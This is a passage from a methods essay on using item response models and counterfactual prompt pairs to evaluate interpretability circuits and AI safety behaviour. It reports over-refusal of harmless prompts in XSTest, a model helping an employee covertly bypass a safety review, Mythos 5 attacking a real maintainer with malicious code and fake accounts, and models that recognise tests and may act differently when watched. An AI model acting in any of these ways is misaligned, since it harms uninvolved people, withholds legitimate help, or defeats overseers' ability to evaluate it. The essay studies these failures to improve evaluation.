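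Reversing the position moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Putting the other person's name in the signal, with the position unchanged, cut the difference to 1.77. The position hypothesis would pass both tests if they were scored only by which name had the higher logit. The sizes of the changes show that the heads transmit both signals, and that position has more than twice as much effect as the name.

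### Errors that the candidates share

The ability scale depends on the pool of candidates. If they all lack the same component, they will all fail the pairs that require it. Calibration then drops those pairs because they don't separate the candidates, and every candidate looks better than it is on the remaining pairs. If most candidates share a shortcut, the pairs on which it works could get the highest discrimination, and θ would measure use of the shortcut.

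The answer key comes from the network, so a mistake is scored as wrong even if every candidate circuit makes it. Researchers can keep a list of the pairs that every candidate fails, report what share of the pool they make up, and run each new circuit on them. A shared shortcut is harder to detect, which is why rehearsing the calibration on a network with a known mechanism matters. If a circuit that uses the shortcut gets a higher ability estimate on that network than the true circuit does, the test is measuring the wrong thing.

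Taking candidates from different sources reduces the risk, but they may be less varied than they seem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the published indirect-object circuit from memory, including the numbers of individual heads, so explanations written by several language models could all restate the same paper.

### Candidates that are nearly copies

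Edited copies of a circuit are not independent respondents. Geng and colleagues' version of the published indirect-object circuit has 963 connections, so a copy with one connection swapped shares the other 962. If 30 such copies had a correlation of 0.9 after accounting for ability, they would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent candidates. Discovery methods can also produce duplicates. On the acronym task, 30 runs of one method produced only four distinct circuits.

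Random damage may also be the wrong kind of variation, because an item that separates an intact circuit from one with half its parts replaced may not separate two carefully built competing circuits.

Edited copies are still useful for finding pairs that are too easy or too hard, since the researcher controls how damaged each copy is. Discrimination estimates need a second check on circuits from other sources. Keeping all copies of a circuit on the same side of the calibration-test split prevents near-duplicates from making the test look better than it is. A report should give the number of independent sources, because readers who see "301 candidates" would otherwise assume there is far more evidence than there is.

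### Overlapping pairs and unusual inputs

Pairs from one template overlap in the same way, and so do pairs with the same replacement prompt. The 720 items in the earlier example come from only 15 templates. How much this matters depends on the network. Franco and colleagues found no clear grouping by wording within each name order in GPT-2 small, so the 15 wordings may add little there but a lot in Pythia-160M. Researchers can hold out whole templates when they test a selection and limit how many pairs use the same replacement prompt.

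Hard pairs may be unlike the inputs a network normally receives. A circuit that fails half of a difficult test could still be accurate on nearly all ordinary sentences. If the researcher knows how likely each pair was to be chosen, reweighting the results can correct for this. Suppose unusual objects appear in 1% of ordinary sentences but in half of the test pairs. A circuit that passes 40% of the pairs with unusual objects and 99% of the rest has a raw score of 69.5%. Weighting the two groups by their frequency in ordinary sentences raises the score to 98.4%.

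Asiaee's method reweights results while the test is running. It always draws some tests from the original range, which keeps any single result from getting a very large weight. One of its ways of calculating confidence limits also reduced the testing needed to certify a result by a factor of 10 to 30. Reweighting can't correct the bias in a fixed set of the most informative pairs, because most other pairs had no chance of selection. Such a set needs a separate random sample as well.

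The reweighted score measures typical accuracy. If the claim is that the network always uses a certain mechanism, failures on unusual sentences count against that claim, however rare they are.

### Failures caused by the intervention

A candidate can also fail because the intervention disturbed it. Geng and colleagues re-examined 100 wrong rankings, and restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of them. The intervention can create false passes too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a 2023 paper on subspace patching, warns that swapping part of an internal state can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

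The replacement prompt can make a pair hard for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism. In the worst Greater-Than cases, the original sentence had a late year such as 94, which has few valid endings, and the replacement had the year 01, which allows almost any ending. Even a small influence from the replacement would then spread probability over many wrong endings.

*What Would Falsify It?* suggests a control in which a swap must change the output in the predicted direction by more than a matched swap that carries no information about the variable in question. For the name task, the matched swap could come from a sentence with the same names in the same order but a different shop. If the informative swap changes the answer on 70% of pairs and the matched one on 20%, only the difference of 50 percentage points is evidence for the claim.

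The same control can screen items. If many otherwise good circuits fail a pair when the replacement carries no relevant change, the pair mainly measures sensitivity to disturbance. Running each sentence with several replacement prompts also helps, since a failure that occurs with only one of them probably comes from that prompt. Neither check guarantees that the disturbance is harmless, because the informative and matched swaps may disturb the circuit in different ways.

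### Explanations that no permitted test separates

Item selection cannot distinguish two explanations that agree on every test the researcher allows, because the divergence between them is 0 on every item. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show how easily this can happen when researchers patch one component at a time.

Suppose two components have outputs a and b, both normally 0, and b recomputes as 2a whenever a changes. In one explanation, the network's output is a + b. In another, it is a + b + a(b − 2a), where the last term is an interaction. If the researcher sets only a, for example to 1, then b becomes 2 and the interaction is 0. If the researcher sets only b, for example to 5, then a stays at 0 and the interaction is again 0. Even thousands of single-component patches would therefore fail to distinguish the two explanations.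 The researcher has to set both components, for example to a = 1 and b = 5, where the predicted outputs differ by 3.

The problem grows with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues considered all polynomial explanations of degree three or less, with straight-line connections between components like the one above. With two components, single patches could not detect 30.0% of the dimensions along which such explanations can differ, and with five components this share rose to 71.4%. Patching the components jointly, with at least four values for each, detected all of the dimensions.

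In 185 runs on three real language models, single patches registered every difference of this kind at least slightly, but the evidence they provided was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that the researchers predicted from the connection had a mean square more than ten times as large with joint patches as with single patches.

An interaction that single patches could miss may be small. Kadu and colleagues tested one connection in the indirect-object circuit, where a head that steers attention away from the repeated name feeds into a name-mover head. In the median run, changing the first head shifted the second head's effect by 2.62% of its usual size. For that connection, a researcher could reuse the single-patch result with little error.

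Researchers can best answer this objection by allowing more kinds of intervention and including joint patches in the item pool from the start. Before scoring any outputs, they can check which internal states a set of patches reaches, which lets them find some blind spots before calibration. If two explanations still predict the same result on every available test, researchers should report both.

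## Counterfactual pairs for safety claims

Safety evaluators also need counterfactual pairs to support claims about why a model behaves safely. If a model refuses to explain how to kill someone, that one prompt can't show whether it refused because of the harm or the word "kill". A good test result also can't show that the model would behave the same way if it didn't detect that it was being tested.

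### Harm and alarming words

Suppose one model refuses harmful requests, and another refuses any request that contains an alarming word. They should respond to these four prompts as follows:

| Prompt | Model that refuses harm | Model that refuses alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person? | Refuses | Refuses |
| How do I kill a Python process? | Answers | Refuses |
| How can I make sure my uncle never wakes up? | Refuses | Answers |
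| How do I close a Python process? | Answers | Answers |

Many items in harmful-request benchmarks resemble the prompt about killing a person, on which the two models agree. The models differ on the prompts about killing a Python process and about the uncle's sleep. A test set needs both of these kinds of prompt, because a model that refused only when an alarming word appeared alongside a human target would handle every prompt here correctly except the one about the uncle.

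To check the claim about tests, an evaluator can give a model the same task with and without signs that it is being tested, such as a note that the run is an evaluation.

### The edit effect

An item response model can treat an edit as a change in difficulty:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b − δ)),

where δ is how much harder the edit makes the item. For the original version, δ is 0. If a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test, removing the signs of a test should also have a δ of 0. If it refuses because of harm, adding an alarming word to a harmless request should have a δ close to 0.

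The table assumes a model with θ = 1, items with a = 1.5, and an edit with δ = 1. The last column gives the approximate number of responses to each version that an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

| Item | Original | Edited | Fall in pass rate | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 81.8% | 50.0% | 31.8 points | 30 |
| b = −3 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.9 points | 1,400 |

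In both rows, the edit divides the odds of passing by about 4.5. On the easy item, the failure rate rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 90, which could matter a great deal for a model that handles millions of requests. But with 30 responses to each version, an evaluator has a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures in either. An evaluator who compares tested and untested behaviour on a saturated benchmark will therefore probably find no difference, even if there is one.

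The edit lowers the pass rate most when b = 0.5, from 68% to 32%, a drop of 36 points. Evaluators who expect an edit to make items harder should choose pairs on which the model passes the original somewhat more than half the time.

### Checking that the effect is constant

The calculation assumes that δ is the same for easy and hard items. For items with equal discrimination, this means the edit always changes the log-odds of passing by the same amount.

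Some edits won't work this way. Suppose an alarming word triggers a filter that blocks 30% of responses, however harmless the request. The pass rate then falls from 99.8% to 69.8% on the easy item, a drop of 5.2 in log-odds, and from 81.8% to 57.2% on the harder one, a drop of 1.2. An evaluator who discarded the easy pairs would lose the clearest evidence of the filter.

To check the assumption, an evaluator can sample each version many times, estimate δ for each pair, and see whether it varies with difficulty. For the pair with b = 0, the standard error of δ is about 0.4 with 30 responses to each version and 0.15 with 200. The evaluator can also fit one model with a single δ and another with a separate δ for each type of item, and compare their predictions on held-out responses. A similar comparison shows whether δ varies between language models.

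### XSTest

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, then made minimal edits to produce 200 clearly harmful prompts. Each harmful prompt has one harmless counterpart, or two if it concerns discrimination or privacy.

Some 2023 models did badly on the harmless prompts. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 24 of 25 questions that placed an alarming act in a safe context, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", in which words associated with danger trigger a refusal even when the question as a whole is harmless.

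Two of the models took the test with and without a system prompt that emphasised safety. The percentages below are full refusals:

| Model and prompts | Without system prompt | With system prompt | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmless | 0.8% | 9.6% | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Mistral, harmful | 23.5% | 87.5% | 64.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2, harmless | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 | 1.3 |
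| Llama 2, harmful | 97.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

In percentage points, the system prompt seems to have made Mistral much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while it mostly made Llama 2 refuse harmless ones. In log-odds, both models seem to have become more willing to refuse almost everything, and the percentage-point changes seem to differ mainly because the models started with different refusal rates. This is consistent with a constant effect but is weak evidence for it, because Mistral's 0.8% is only two prompts and Llama 2's 99.5% leaves only one harmful prompt that it didn't fully refuse.

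Separate averages for harmful and harmless prompts also hide how often a model handles both prompts in a pair correctly. Suppose one model refuses both prompts in half the pairs and answers both in the rest. A second model handles both prompts correctly in half the pairs and both incorrectly in the rest. Each model scores 50% on the harmful prompts and 50% on the harmless ones. If a pass requires handling both prompts correctly, the first model passes 0% of pairs and the second passes 50%.

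Röttger and colleagues caution against treating a good XSTest score as evidence of general strength, because the test reveals only specific weaknesses. They used a temperature of zero, which gives roughly one fixed response per prompt, and found that tiny changes in wording sometimes turned a refusal into an answer. Estimating δ for a single pair would require repeated sampling.

The two prompts in a pair may also measure different traits. In WildJailbreak, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless prompts, Ai2 found that the harmful ones were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning. If the same is true of XSTest pairs, better reasoning would change the gap between the two prompts, and the edit effect estimated with a single θ would wrongly include that change.

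### Explaining behaviour with CHIVE

Evaluators often don't know in advance which feature of a prompt matters. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for such features. The pipeline samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures the effect of each edit over another 30 responses. A separate judge scores how well the results support the proposed explanation.

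In one case, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses about a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns a random number that can exceed "max". When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that the original names caused the error. In another case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review. CHIVE traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

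Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three interpretability tools that read a network's internal activations, including sparse autoencoders. An AI agent read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. On Gemma 3, the tools changed the agent's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

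The researchers also trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Training substantially improved the models' predictions on new cases, including prompts from a different source. But in a further test, two small models trained on the same data each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the test gave no evidence that either model used information about itself that was unavailable to the other.

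CHIVE counts an edit as effective if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is at most 15 points. It leaves out edits in between. An edit's classification therefore depends heavily on the starting rate. An edit that divides the odds of a behaviour by nine lowers a rate of 75% to 25%, so it counts as effective. The same edit lowers 95% to 68%, which CHIVE leaves out, and 99% to 92%, which counts as ineffective.

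Low rates cause a similar problem. CHIVE investigates only behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues point out that even eliminating a behaviour with a 30% rate can't change that rate by 50 points. The 30% threshold would exclude many safety failures, which are often rare.

Thirty responses are enough to confirm a 50-point change but not to rule out a smaller one. If an edit lowered the true rate from 50% to 25%, the measured change would be within 15 points about a fifth of the time. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) ran CHIVE on another model with only ten responses per prompt, which makes small effects harder to detect.

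### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

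Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary just before the model submitted the code. They added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no statements to 16.

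With more than about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 statements it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

When a model attacks in every run, the attack rate can hide the effect of an edit, just as an easy item can. Suppose the statements lowered the true rate from 99.9% to 95%. The odds of attacking would fall by a factor of more than 50, but there would still be a 28% chance of seeing an attack in all 25 runs. The replay therefore doesn't show that the information had no effect, although a model that attacks 95% of the time is only slightly safer. To measure the effect, researchers would need scenarios in which the model attacks about half the time.

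The replay is stronger evidence that asking a model about an action cannot replace letting it act. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. This mismatch depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

### Models that recognise tests

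Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5, both newer Anthropic models. But the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned one in only 2% of runs. Their lower rates could reflect safer behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

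If a model can recognise tests, an item can seem to measure safety much better than it does. Suppose two models would each behave safely half the time in real use. One recognises 90% of tests and always behaves safely when it does, so it passes 95% of items. The other never recognises a test and passes 50%. The items separate the models very well, but only because one model recognises tests. An evaluator who selected items by their information could end up with the ones that look most like tests.

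Checks for differential item functioning can reveal an item that is easier to recognise than the rest, but they won't help if all the items are equally recognisable.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. If a model believes that its targets are simulated, it may attack because it thinks nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether a model suspects that its behaviour is being tested and whether it thinks the environment is fake.

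Counterfactual pairs can help if an edit changes how often a model suspects it is being tested. But some models suspect this almost everywhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which one pre-release model considered the possibility in 96% of cases.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested 96% of the time on the original version and 90% of the time on a more realistic one. If it always behaves safely when suspicious and half the time otherwise, its pass rates are 98% and 95%. Suspicion raises the pass rate by 50 points, but the gap between versions is only 3 points, which can seem reassuring. Dividing that gap by the 6-point difference in suspicion recovers the 50-point effect, but the estimate is very noisy, with a standard error of about 14 points even with 1,000 responses to each version.

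This correction works only if the edit affects behaviour solely through suspicion and the evaluator can measure suspicion accurately. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified an alignment test in 45%. It may have had suspicions that it didn't mention, or the question may have prompted them.

Making the scenario more realistic is also hard. A commenter on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the CHIVE work, points out that a convincing test in which a model could cause serious harm is difficult to build. The commenter argues that interpretability tools are most likely to be useful in such cases because prompt edits work poorly. That is plausible, but CHIVE's negative results on simpler behaviour are a reason not to rely on the tools yet.

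### What researchers have tried with IRT

Researchers have fitted item response models to individual safety prompts. Ai2's model covered the XSTest prompts, but Ai2 reported no edit effects. The XSTest, CHIVE and AISI studies compared raw rates without using IRT.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came closest, using system prompts that announced an evaluation and asked for caution. Median ability rose by 1.69 with these prompts, which corresponds in the edit-effect model to a δ of −1.69 shared by all items. They did not estimate δ separately for different kinds of item.

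No published study appears to have fitted the edit-effect model to pairs of safety prompts, tested whether δ is constant, or selected pairs to measure δ precisely. XSTest would be a convenient starting point, but many current models pass nearly all its harmful prompts, so researchers would first have to write harder pairs. They could then estimate δ on some model families and use it to predict how much the edits change other families' pass rates. If those predictions are no more accurate than ones that assume the same percentage-point change for every pair, the edit-effect model isn't worth fitting.
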